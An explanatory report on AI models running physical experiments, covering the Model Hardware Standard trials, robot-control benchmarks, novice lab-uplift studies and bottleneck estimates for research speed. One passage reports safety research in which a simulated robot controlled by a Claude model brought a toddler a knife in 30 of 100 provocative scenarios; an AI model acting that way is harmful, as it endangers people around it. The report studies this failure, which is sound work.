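Random order is also a weak baseline, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The best well contained the highest strength of its oxidant, so trying each oxidant at full strength first would have found it within six injections. However, it is easy to pick a good rule after seeing the answer. Comparing the language model with several simple rules and a conventional optimisation program, over many plates, would show whether its chemical knowledge helps.

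### Connecting models to instruments

Each of these laboratories needed its own software to link the model to the machines. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a trial of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which is meant to let any AI agent operate any device that has a programming interface. Anthropic began developing it with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute.

MHS gives each device a driver, a program that translates simple commands such as "read the temperature" or "set the temperature" into the device's own language. The driver also contains notes in plain English, such as how heavy a robot arm is, which a user can write or dictate to an agent. Some of these notes record knowledge that nobody had written down before. The driver turns the notes into a reference file that lists what the device measures, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. An agent can operate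 the device step by step, or write a program that runs many steps without the agent's involvement.

QuEra, which builds quantum computers, used MHS to have Claude work on a laser that must stay at an exact frequency. Vibration or a change in temperature can knock the laser onto a wrong frequency where it looks stable, and an expert then needs 5 to 10 minutes to bring it back. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how Claude tried recovery methods on the real laser, read the results and refined its approach, often overnight. The finished program recovered the laser in 695 of 700 tests, taking at most about 14 seconds. The laser also slipped 43 times by itself during the project, and the program recovered it every time.

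Claude then ran about 12,500 trials, adjusting 12 settings that control how steadily the laser holds its frequency. On an independent instrument, its settings matched a specialist's across most of the range. They also removed a disturbance that the specialist had missed because the instruments people normally watch don't show it. The specialist tuned by eye, drawing on years of practice, while Claude measured far more often, so at least some skills that people learn through long physical practice can also come from systematic trials.

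The program that recovers the laser runs without Claude. This is sensible because a fixed program is fast and people can inspect it, but it also means that the model stopped experimenting once it had found a method. During the project, QuEra's laser expert several times stopped the agent from pursuing ideas that looked right but were wrong. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the MHS trials, also reports that Claude couldn't diagnose faults in the physical equipment. OpenAI describes similar work in which an agent carried out standard measurements on a quantum chip that nobody had calibrated before.

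In a trial at the drug company Genentech, Claude was adjusting how fast a robot drew up liquids when a protein solution began to foam. Claude mistook the resulting errors for software bugs. According to noze, it retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more bubbles. After the researchers explained that bubbles were the cause and told it to move to a clean well and mix less, it did so for the rest of the run.

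Someone at the bench would probably have seen the foam immediately. But in another trial, by Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera detected bubbles in a tube, and the system looked for a connected device that could help and suggested spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge. A camera and some advice about foam are much cheaper than a robot body, but they only help with problems that someone has thought to point a camera at.

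Researchers at Carnegie Mellon deliberately created six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate and a disconnected camera. The system stopped all six before anything moved. The designers could anticipate these faults, unlike the foam at Genentech. In a later experiment at Carnegie Mellon, the agent found that its strongest samples exceeded what the instrument could measure. It discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and ran the experiment again without help.

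### Robots that use ordinary equipment

MHS works only with equipment that has a programming interface, which most laboratory equipment lacks. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) reports that scientists use an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of instrument, of which only a few hundred have automated versions. Michelle Lee, the head of the robotics company Medra, says an automated centrifuge costs $80,000 and an ordinary one $2,000. Medra therefore uses general-purpose robot arms to operate equipment designed for people. Scientists correct the robot as they would a new assistant, for example by telling it to lower the pipette further.

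This approach suits work such as pressing buttons, twisting caps and moving tubes, but other work is still far beyond it. *Nautilus* describes a graduate student who implants tiny lenses in the brains of mice. She has to fit each animal's head into a metal frame, and she adjusts her aim according to how the skull looks and feels. She finds it hard to explain her technique to a trainee. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, called Lee's plan to switch to humanoid robots within three years "science fiction". Lee expects robots to take five to ten years to reach full human dexterity.

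Lack of touch is one reason for the difficulty. Goldberg estimates that a human hand has about 15,000 sensors, while most of the large robot models released through 2024 used no touch sensing. A camera can show a robot where a pipette is, but not always when its tip meets plastic. Yet in late 2025, robots from Physical Intelligence used only cameras and simple pincers to spread peanut butter, turn a sock inside out and use a key. The roboticist Benjie Holson had chosen these tasks because he thought they would need a sense of touch or many-fingered hands. So touch may matter less than it seems, at least for chores where a small slip does no harm, but a slip during brain surgery on a mouse would ruin the experiment.

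By autumn 2026, language models not built specifically for robotics could control robots well. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with very good results after five attempts. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports tests of Astra on a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. When the model controlled the robot using camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at an object-selection task, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. Each attempt with the cameras cost about $5. When the model instead worked from written descriptions and chose from a list of prepared movements, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier task. Seeing the scene and choosing its own movements evidently helped, though the test doesn't show which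 mattered more.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) cites research in which Astra also beat the best vision-language-action models at handling objects. Because Astra is a general-purpose model, its success suggests that much of what a robot controller needs can come from data other than recorded robot movements.

But Bhamidipaty and colleagues also found a gap between what models know and what they notice. They gave Claude models everyday situations, first in writing and then as the controller of a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved safely in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often models would fail in everyday use. In a laboratory,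 a model might know that a solvent is flammable but fail to notice the hotplate next to it.

### Fetching a ball and passing the butter

*Project Fetch* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a small trial in August 2025 that tested how much a model helps people work with an unfamiliar robot. Eight Anthropic employees without much robotics experience formed two teams, one with Claude and one without, and each team had to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its largest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

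In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 work without a human team, though a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. Claude took less than ten minutes to do four tasks that had taken one team 181 minutes and the other 361. These were mainly programming tasks, such as reading the camera and detecting the ball. Claude moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but still couldn't control it well enough to fetch it.

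People using a handheld controller had nudged the ball back by watching where it rolled and correcting the next push, which requires quick judgement about a moving object. But a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball automatically. The robot's body and software control were therefore both good enough for the task, but Claude lacked the skill to control the body precisely.

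*Butter-Bench* (2025) tested models on a robot that needed even less dexterity. The model could drive and turn the robot, send it to a point on a map, take photographs and exchange messages with people. The tasks were parts of a household errand, delivering butter. The best models scored 40% and people averaged 95%. Extra training for embodied reasoning didn't improve the models' scores.

Those scores are from October 2025, and models have since become much better at spatial tasks. *Blueprint-Bench 2*, also from Andon Labs, has models draw floor plans of apartments from about 20 photographs each. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human score of 0.586, where 1 is a perfect plan. Google's embodied-reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, came near the bottom, but it is also older. Drawing a good floor plan doesn't show that a model could deliver butter, but it removes one likely reason for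 the earlier failures. Tests of robot control have also become more demanding. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces one in which a model practises each task five times with a simulated humanoid, keeps only its notes and code, and then performs the task in ten new scenes.

### Whether an instrument counts as a body

Claude had something like a body when it experimented on QuEra's laser, because it controlled sensors and actuators. It moved the laser's parts, measured what happened and tried again. GPT-5 had less control at Ginkgo, where it submitted a design for a whole plate and received the results after other software and people had done the work. In the protein experiment, Claude had no body, because it controlled none of the equipment that made and tested its proteins.

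If the laser and Ginkgo's carts count as bodies, the claim that experiments require a body gives no reason to build robots with hands. The protein designs would still be a counterexample, unless equipment at another company also counts as Claude's body.

If only a general-purpose body counts, the work at Ginkgo and QuEra refutes the claim that all experiments need one. People did some of the work a body would have done, such as diluting ingredients and checking for solids, and the project might have failed without them. This shows that the project needed hands, but not that the model needed its own. The counterexamples cover only experiments that somebody had already adapted for machines. Ginkgo could automate its measurements because its test protein glows, and many proteins don't.

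The case for a general-purpose body is strongest for the work that remains after this kind of preparation, such as loading ingredients, freeing a jammed rack and using equipment without a programming interface. Automating one centrifuge costs an extra $78,000, by Lee's figures. If the extra cost were the same for each of ten instruments, a robot that operated the ordinary versions would save the laboratory money if it was reliable and cost less than $780,000.

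A model can also learn only a limited amount about the world through instruments. Claude learned from its experiments how QuEra's laser responds to its controls, but it couldn't diagnose equipment faults that its measurements didn't explain. A robot with a camera could look behind the laser for a loose cable, but it would still have to recognise that the cable was the problem. At Genentech, Claude didn't recognise that foam was the problem until someone explained it.

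## Experiments carried out by people under a model's direction

People can also do all the physical work in an experiment that a model directs. In 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 propose improvements to a common laboratory procedure. Scientists carried out the proposed changes and sent back the results. According to OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), the improved procedure was 79 times as efficient as the original.

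### A 79-fold improvement

The procedure was molecular cloning, which biologists use to copy a piece of DNA. They join the piece to a carrier and put the joined DNA into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Bacteria that have taken up the DNA grow into visible colonies, so counting the colonies shows how well the procedure worked. The figure of 79 means the same amount of DNA produced 79 times as many colonies with the correct sequence.

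GPT-5 worked on the two steps separately. For joining the DNA, it proposed eight to ten variations in each of five rounds, 44 in total. Scientists tested each one and compared its colony count with that of the standard procedure, and the best results went into the prompt for the next round. If the laboratory didn't have an ingredient for a variation, they left that variation for a later round. For getting the DNA into bacteria, GPT-5 proposed 13 variations in a single batch, and the scientists chose the best. The prompts followed a fixed form, and nobody suggested ideas to the model.

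At this stage, the scientists measured each variation only once, and the best of many single measurements is usually partly luck. If all 44 variations were exactly as good as the standard procedure, and the measurement errors followed a bell curve, the best result would still look about 2.2 standard deviations better on average. When the scientists retested the top eight variations of the joining step, many had smaller effects than before. OpenAI suspects that one group of variations usually did little but occasionally produced a very high count, which kept it in later rounds. GPT-5 was therefore partly learning from noise. A variation from the fifth round did hold up, and the final figures come from three independent repeats.

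In those repeats, joining the DNA improved 2.6-fold and getting it into bacteria improved 36-fold. Most of the 79-fold gain therefore came from the one batch that GPT-5 proposed without seeing any results, and much less came from the five rounds of feedback. OpenAI thinks the fixed prompts kept the model trying new ideas instead of refining its good ones.

The 36-fold improvement came from handling the bacteria in a way that biologists generally avoid because they consider these cells fragile, but the cells tolerated it well. Someone with years of bench work might have dismissed the idea out of habit, so practical experience can get in the way of a good experiment. The other improvement came from adding two proteins that, as far as OpenAI knows, nobody had used together in a laboratory method. Either protein alone made the procedure less efficient than the original, so a scientist who tested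 them one at a time would have rejected both.

OpenAI didn't have human experts or a conventional search program propose variations under the same conditions, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 proposes better ones than they would. OpenAI says the improvements are specific to its test system, and it doesn't expect the new way of joining DNA to compete with the simpler standard method for most purposes. Even so, the project is another counterexample to the claim that a model needs its own body to run experiments.

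### Robot hands and human hands

Red Queen Bio and its partner Robot on Rails also built a robot that could carry out the procedure from written instructions. A language model turned the instructions into actions, a vision system found the tubes and plates, and a planner worked out the robot's movements. The researchers tested the robot on the standard procedure and on the best variation from the first round, not on the final version, which had the 79-fold gain.

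The variation was 2.39 times as efficient as the standard procedure when people did the work and 2.13 times as efficient, or 89% of the human figure, when the robot did it. But the robot's colony counts were about a tenth of what people got.

The ratio can stay the same despite such a loss because the loss affects both procedures. Suppose people got 100 colonies with the standard procedure and 239 with the variation. A robot that lost nine-tenths of each would get 10 and about 24, and the variation would still look 2.4 times as good. So a model can use a robot like this to find which of two procedures works better, though less reliably, because chance typically changes a count of 100 by about 10% and a count of 10 by about 30%. The robot would be a poor choice for biologists who clone DNA to build large collections, since they need the colonies themselves.

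The people and the robot followed the same procedures, so the tenfold difference is a rough measure of what the written procedures left out. OpenAI lists the precision of liquid handling, temperature control and the nuances of handling cells by hand as areas for improvement. Engineers could close some of the gap by calibrating the robot better, so not all of it comes from tacit knowledge. GPT-5 benefited from the scientists' skill without having to describe it. Giving the model this robot as a body would have made the experiment worse, although this was an early machine and later ones may do better.

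### Beginners with a model to ask

Red Queen Bio's scientists already knew how to handle cells. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a large trial to measure how much a model helps people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Researchers worried that models might help beginners misuse biology, so the tasks imitated the stages of making a virus, with a harmless virus as the product.

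The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and another 76 to use the internet alone. Before the assignment, everyone had received four hours of training in how to use models. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. Participants had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

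The five tasks were using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, cloning DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. The main question was how many people would complete the middle three. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

With so few successes, a difference of one person means very little. The researchers had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% in a survey. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result doesn't show that the models were useless.

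Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis, which they designed after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that access to models made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate disadvantage to more than a doubling, but probably not a tripling. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site concludes that there was probably no large effect on completing the three core tasks, and notes that the conditions were deliberately very hard for beginners.

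People with models did get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones. The clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 69% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. Those with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was larger and significant among people who attended nearly every session.

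The 55% who succeeded had neither a teacher nor a model, yet they learned to keep cells free of contamination and to judge by eye whether the cells were healthy. The researchers had expected far fewer to succeed, because scientists traditionally learn such skills from a mentor. Evidently, people can gain some tacit knowledge from public sources and a few weeks of practice.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video shows how a skilled person's hands move, which is hard to describe in writing. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants who had models came to think the models helped them less, while those who didn't became more convinced that a model would have helped.

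### Bad advice on a task that needs no hands

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the trial based on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It concentrates on the cloning task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before starting work at the bench, and could make both choices at a computer.

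According to the notebooks, 29 of the 77 people with models had plans that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. In their last attempts, another 27 people used the wrong materials, and four used the right materials but the wrong method. The remaining 17 never requested any materials. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, so most of those who failed seemed to have lacked manual skill. But many had requested several alternatives, including the right materials, and then used the wrong ones.

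By a rough estimate from these figures, bad plans and failures at the bench mattered about equally. If all 77 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded at the bench, about 32 would have completed the task. If the plans had stayed as they were but nobody had made a mistake at the bench, 29 would have completed it.

The estimate assumes that people with bad plans would have done as well at the bench as people with good ones, but those with bad plans may have been less careful or less able in general. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say only that the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%. The reanalysis also doesn't show that the models made people's choices worse. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates, though the group with models made its first requests sooner.

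The models often gave wrong advice about materials. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so they think a new trial could find a larger benefit. They assessed the advice rather than people's results at the bench, so the size of that benefit is unknown. Better advice would also not remove the other obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

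AI models develop so quickly that such trials are hard to keep up to date. METR, which evaluates AI models and helped with the trial, puts the cost at $1.9 million and notes that companies released four new leading models while the trial was running. Participants had access to GPT-5, the model that directed the work at Red Queen Bio, only for about the last two weeks.

A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had more encouraging results. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology to get bacteria to produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without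 it.

If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the other group, but the attempts it describes add up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what the model could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the pilot mainly as a way to learn how to run such studies.

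### Answering questions and giving directions

In both trials, the models answered questions, and the participants decided what to ask and when. This arrangement relies on the beginner to notice that something is wrong. If her cells are dying but look normal to her, she won't ask about them, and the model will get no information about the problem. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image. A beginner may also be unable to tell a bad answer from a good one.

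It isn't clear that more pictures would have helped. People who uploaded more images, or used the models more, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But the people who used the models most may have been those having the most trouble, so this comparison could hide a benefit.

GPT-5 had more authority at Red Queen Bio, where it decided which experiments to run and the scientists ran them. It received colony counts but had no view of the bench. It didn't need a camera because the scientists knew how to follow a procedure and what could go wrong. A model that directs beginners would need to see their mistakes, since beginners can't be relied on to report them.

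While designing their study, Romero-Severson and colleagues let volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech. Its instructions frequently included pressing a red button on equipment that had no red button. The volunteers also found the sound and video distracting and mostly relied on the text. For the pilot, the researchers switched to a text-based model, which seemed to solve the problem. However, its answers were often so long that they slowed people down.

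### A model that watches through smart glasses

LabOS, a system from Stanford and Princeton, lets a model watch a scientist work continuously (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025). The scientist wears lightweight glasses with a camera and a display. The glasses send the model a video clip every five to ten seconds, and the model compares it with the written procedure. The display then shows the next step or a warning, for example that the wearer has broken sterile technique.

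Cong and colleagues first tested whether existing models could follow videos of laboratory work. Researchers recorded more than 200 sessions of real laboratory work, and experts marked the steps and errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at writing out the procedure from a video, but scored only 2.86 out of 5. Leading models scored about 2 out of 5 at finding errors. Cong and colleagues then trained a model on laboratory videos, and its largest version detected errors with more than 90% accuracy in recordings not used in training. The model improved through video and experts' notes, without handling anything itself.

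The system's *Supplementary Methods and Notes* explain that half of the videos contained errors, which is probably far more than in normal work. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is an error, and one procedure in 20 contains an error. In 1,000 procedures, it would catch 45 of the 50 errors but also raise 95 false alarms. About two in three warnings would be wrong, so people might start to ignore them.

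Cong and colleagues also used LabOS to train junior scientists in a delicate step of genetically modifying cells. They recorded experts doing it, and the system then guided the juniors, who achieved an efficiency of over 80%. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* reports that the juniors trained with LabOS for a week, and that Cong couldn't tell their results from experts'. But Cong co-leads the project, and the paper reports no comparison group. More than half of Active Site's beginners learned to grow cells without a model, so a week of practice with a colleague or a good video might have worked as well. Kourosh Darvish of the University of Toronto, who wasn't involved, told the magazine that the work was promising but that the field needs common standards for evaluating such work.

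Other researchers have used a similar system to make things as well as to train people. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) describes mixed-reality goggles for work in a cleanroom, a dust-free room for making very small devices. The goggles track where the wearer is looking and show alerts and guidance. Researchers used them to develop a soft, very thin probe that recorded brain signals in a mouse. This shows that a person can do delicate work with a model monitoring and guiding them, but the researchers may have been able to develop the probe without the model.

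*From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a review of smart glasses, argues that a system must recognise an error early enough for help to arrive before the error spreads. A model that receives ten-second clips can remind someone to take a tube out of an incubator. But if the person picks up the wrong bottle, the contents may be in the sample before the clip reaches the model. Shorter clips and faster models would reduce the delay. To prevent the most serious mistakes, the model could also tell the person to show each bottle to the camera before opening it.

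*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes simulated medical emergencies in which a human expert, rather than a model, gave directions. Crew members wore the same kind of glasses, which sent live video to a physician elsewhere. The 15 teams analysed had fewer communication breakdowns than teams using radio, but their calls took longer than phone calls. Physicians sometimes missed what they needed to see, and shared visual attention averaged only 56%. The rest of the crew also overheard less of the conversation.

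These physicians had treated many patients themselves, so a lack of bodily experience can't explain their difficulties. Someone else chose where the camera pointed. A model with a robot body would avoid this problem by turning its own camera, but a model without one could ask the wearer to look left, or could use a second camera fixed above the bench.

Fixed cameras can also watch several rooms at once, which no single body could do. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of what scientists want from AI during physical work, a cell biologist imagined a system that would follow tasks in different rooms and sound an alert where she was working if somebody left an incubator open in an empty equipment room. A robot at her bench would be no more able than she was to notice the incubator. Scientists in the study also wanted help remembering their place in a procedure.

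### Hiring people by software

A model outside a laboratory has to find someone to do physical work. RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks, such as inspecting a shop or collecting a package. By December 2026, it claimed more than 787,000 profiles and listings in over 100 countries. The news site The Debrief, citing a report in *Nature*, says a small group of scientists have offered their skills there. It also reports that an AI engineer who used the site found "a few legit things" and a lot of spam.

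Agents may post only a minority of the tasks. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 tasks on the site and found that 99 (32.7%) came through the software connections that agents use.

The site shows that software can hire people in many places without belonging to an institution, but this is weak evidence that it could run experiments through them. A worker can prove with a photograph that they visited a shop, but not that a sample stayed cold on the way to a laboratory, and anyone paid on completion has a reason to say it did. An agent that needs a measurement would usually do better to order it from a company that sells laboratory tests, as Anthropic's staff did for Claude's protein designs. Such a company already employs trained people and has a reputation to protect.

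### How much depends on tacit knowledge

Those trained people supply what written instructions leave out, but this tacit knowledge comes in different kinds. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak distinguish judgement that experts could write down but usually haven't, bodily skills such as muscle memory, and knowledge that a group holds collectively. A model can acquire the first kind by reading or by questioning an expert. The person or robot doing the work needs the bodily skills. It is less clear who needs the collective knowledge, because a model that directs a laboratory may have to learn which member of staff to ask.

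Jia and colleagues also estimate how long a person takes to learn each skill. Manual techniques such as pipetting take days with supervision and weeks without it. Running a procedure in the right order and recognising common failures each take weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that no document describes takes years. Jia and colleagues based these estimates on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on measurements. The Active Site trial supports the lower end, since many beginners learned to grow cells within eight weeks. It also shows that basic skills don't guarantee success in a long procedure, because only nine of 153 people completed all three core tasks.

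If this ordering is right, it favours delegating the manual work to people. A technician with a few months of practice can do much of it, while the skills that take longest to learn mostly involve judging what to change and what went wrong. Success would then depend mainly on whether a model can make those judgements without ever having worked at a bench.

The evidence is mixed on whether a body would help models direct experiments. GPT-5 suggested a cell-handling method that experienced people avoid, and it worked. The models in the Active Site trial gave wrong advice about DNA sequences, which bench experience would not have corrected. But at Genentech, Claude mistook foam for a software bug, and someone who had often pipetted protein solutions would probably not have made that mistake.

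Live video can show a model some of what a trained person would otherwise notice and report, such as skipped steps, wrong bottles, lapses in sterile technique and incubations that run too long. It also lets a model collect examples of skilled work, as LabOS did with its recordings of experts, and beginners can watch those recordings instead of searching YouTube. Trained people are still useful because they carry out steps consistently, as the robot's missing colonies show, and respond to problems within a second or two, before a model has received the clip.

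The camera can't capture some information, such as the feel of a sticking pipette plunger or the smell of a spoiled culture. A robot with the right sensors could send these readings directly to the model. This is the clearest advantage a body would have in this kind of work, though separate sensors would capture some of the readings more cheaply. Experienced technicians can also report anything odd, but beginners don't yet know how a plunger normally feels, so the model would have to prompt them at the right moment.

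## Surveys and estimates of what limits the pace of research

People can carry out a model's experiments, but trained people are scarce and work limited hours. Robots might do the same work faster, more cheaply or in greater numbers. How much that would speed up research depends on how much of the work is manual and what else causes delays.

### What scientists report

In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and the MIT research group FutureTech published *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study of how scientists use AI. It combined a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research.

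Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week would let someone do about 21% more work. The real gain may be smaller, because scientists have to check what the models produce. Codreanu told Scientific American that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the saved time on checking. If the seven hours don't already allow for this, spending a quarter of them on checking would reduce the gain to about 15%.

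The survey also suggests why AI helps less with lab experiments. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. To check a predicted protein function, a biologist has to make the protein and test it, whereas a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules.

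*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the scientists it covers named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Most of the scientists were therefore limited mainly by something else. Data collection can also mean interviewing people or waiting for telescope time, which a robot with hands would not help with.

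All these figures are self-reported. Nobody timed the scientists' work, and few people can accurately remember what slowed them down two years ago. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted people who use AI a lot.

A growing backlog is also ambiguous. Suppose a chemist used to have five ideas a month and test four, and with a model's help she now has twenty and still tests four. Her backlog grows by sixteen ideas a month instead of one, although she tests ideas as fast as before. Whether she needs a robot depends on how good the extra ideas are, which the study didn't assess. Codreanu told Gamble that many of the extra ideas seem worth considering. But about half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, so some of the backlog may be plausible but not very interesting.

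Researchers at AI companies also expect testing to be the bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and research funders. OpenAI's survey results sound more optimistic. In *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98% of the scientists who answered expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. However, these scientists had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for academics, and the figure measures their expectations rather than any observed speedup. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages, and reading faster doesn't shorten the time cells take to grow in an experiment.

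### The bottleneck formula

Making one part of a job faster helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time. Computer engineers call the formula for this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with several processors in 1967:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the work that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose that thinking (including planning, analysis and writing) takes 40% of a project's time, manual work takes 30%, and waiting for cells or reactions takes 30%. If a model makes the thinking instant, p is 0.4 and p/s is zero, so the project goes 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as fast.

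When several parts get faster, each part's share of the time is divided by its own speed-up. If thinking is instant and handwork becomes three times as fast, the remaining time is 0.3/3 + 0.3 = 0.4 of the original, a speed-up of 2.5. If handwork takes no time, only the waiting is left and the speed-up is 3.3. So in this example, a robot could at most double the pace of a project that already had instant thinking.

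Speeding up handwork helps more as thinking gets faster. If people still did the thinking at their usual speed, tripling the speed of handwork would make the project 1.25 times as fast. If thinking were already instant, the same improvement would make the project 1.5 times as fast as with instant thinking alone. The case for laboratory robots therefore gets stronger as models improve, even if the robots don't. But a laboratory that can divide the handwork among three technicians gets the same speed-up without a robot.

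The 40/30/30 split is an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table adds two other invented projects, one dominated by slow cell cultures and the other by delicate manual work. In every column, thinking is assumed to take no time.

| Thinking / handwork / waiting | Handwork unchanged | Handwork 3 times as fast | Handwork instant | Half as many experiments, handwork unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
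| 40% / 30% / 30% | 1.67 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 20% / 10% / 70% | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.43 | 2.5 |
| 30% / 60% / 10% | 1.43 | 3.3 | 10 | 2.9 |

A robot would help very little with the cell cultures and a great deal with the manual project. But robots are worst at this kind of manual work, such as the mouse surgery that a graduate student could barely explain to her trainee.

Some of the waiting that the formula treats as fixed is time spent waiting for a person. If a 12-hour incubation starts at 5 p.m., it ends at 5 a.m., and the sample sits until someone arrives at 9 a.m. A robot or a night shift would remove those four hours, a quarter of the total wait.

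### Running fewer experiments

The last column of the table assumes the model chooses experiments so well that the project needs only half as many. In the first project, this saves as much time as a perfect robot would, and cutting a third of the experiments would save as much as tripling the speed of handwork. Avoiding an experiment saves the waiting as well as the handwork, while a robot saves only the handwork.

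*AI for Science爆发* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, summarises an interview with Yuan Cao, a former Google DeepMind scientist. He thinks slow, expensive physical testing is the main obstacle to AI in science, and that the ways around it are automated laboratories and a higher success rate per experiment. He adds that robots are still too slow and imprecise.

Halving the number of experiments is plausible. The agent that looked for the best dye reaction took about half as many measurements as a random order would have needed, although random order is easy to beat. In machine-learning research, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human experts. There is little reason to assume that this advantage would carry over to the first project in the table, since the same model did poorly on decisions from real biology laboratories. If it did carry over, the project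 would go 3.8 times as fast with no change to the handwork.

Running fewer experiments also saves less time when they run in parallel, because a plate with half as many full wells takes just as long to incubate. Some experiments, such as repeats, are needed to make the result trustworthy, and a model that skipped them to save time would get more wrong answers.

### How much of science is handwork

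Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates that hands-on tasks take 38% to 41% of research hours in agriculture, biomedicine, chemistry and materials science, but only about 4% in most fields, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

Anthropic's economists calculated that if AI did all the work that isn't physical, output would rise 15 to 16 times in most fields, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science. The ceiling is about 16 because they assumed that AI could do an hour of a researcher's work, which costs $95, for about $6. They estimated that wide adoption of AI with its present abilities would bring gains of 2.02 times in statistics and 1.41 times in chemistry.

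For a field with 40% handwork, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of only 2.3 if everything else becomes 16 times as fast. Anthropic's model gives a higher figure, probably because in it scientists can replace some slow handwork with faster analysis. For example, a chemist might simulate a hundred compounds and make only the best five. If so, the higher figure already includes some of the benefit of choosing experiments better.

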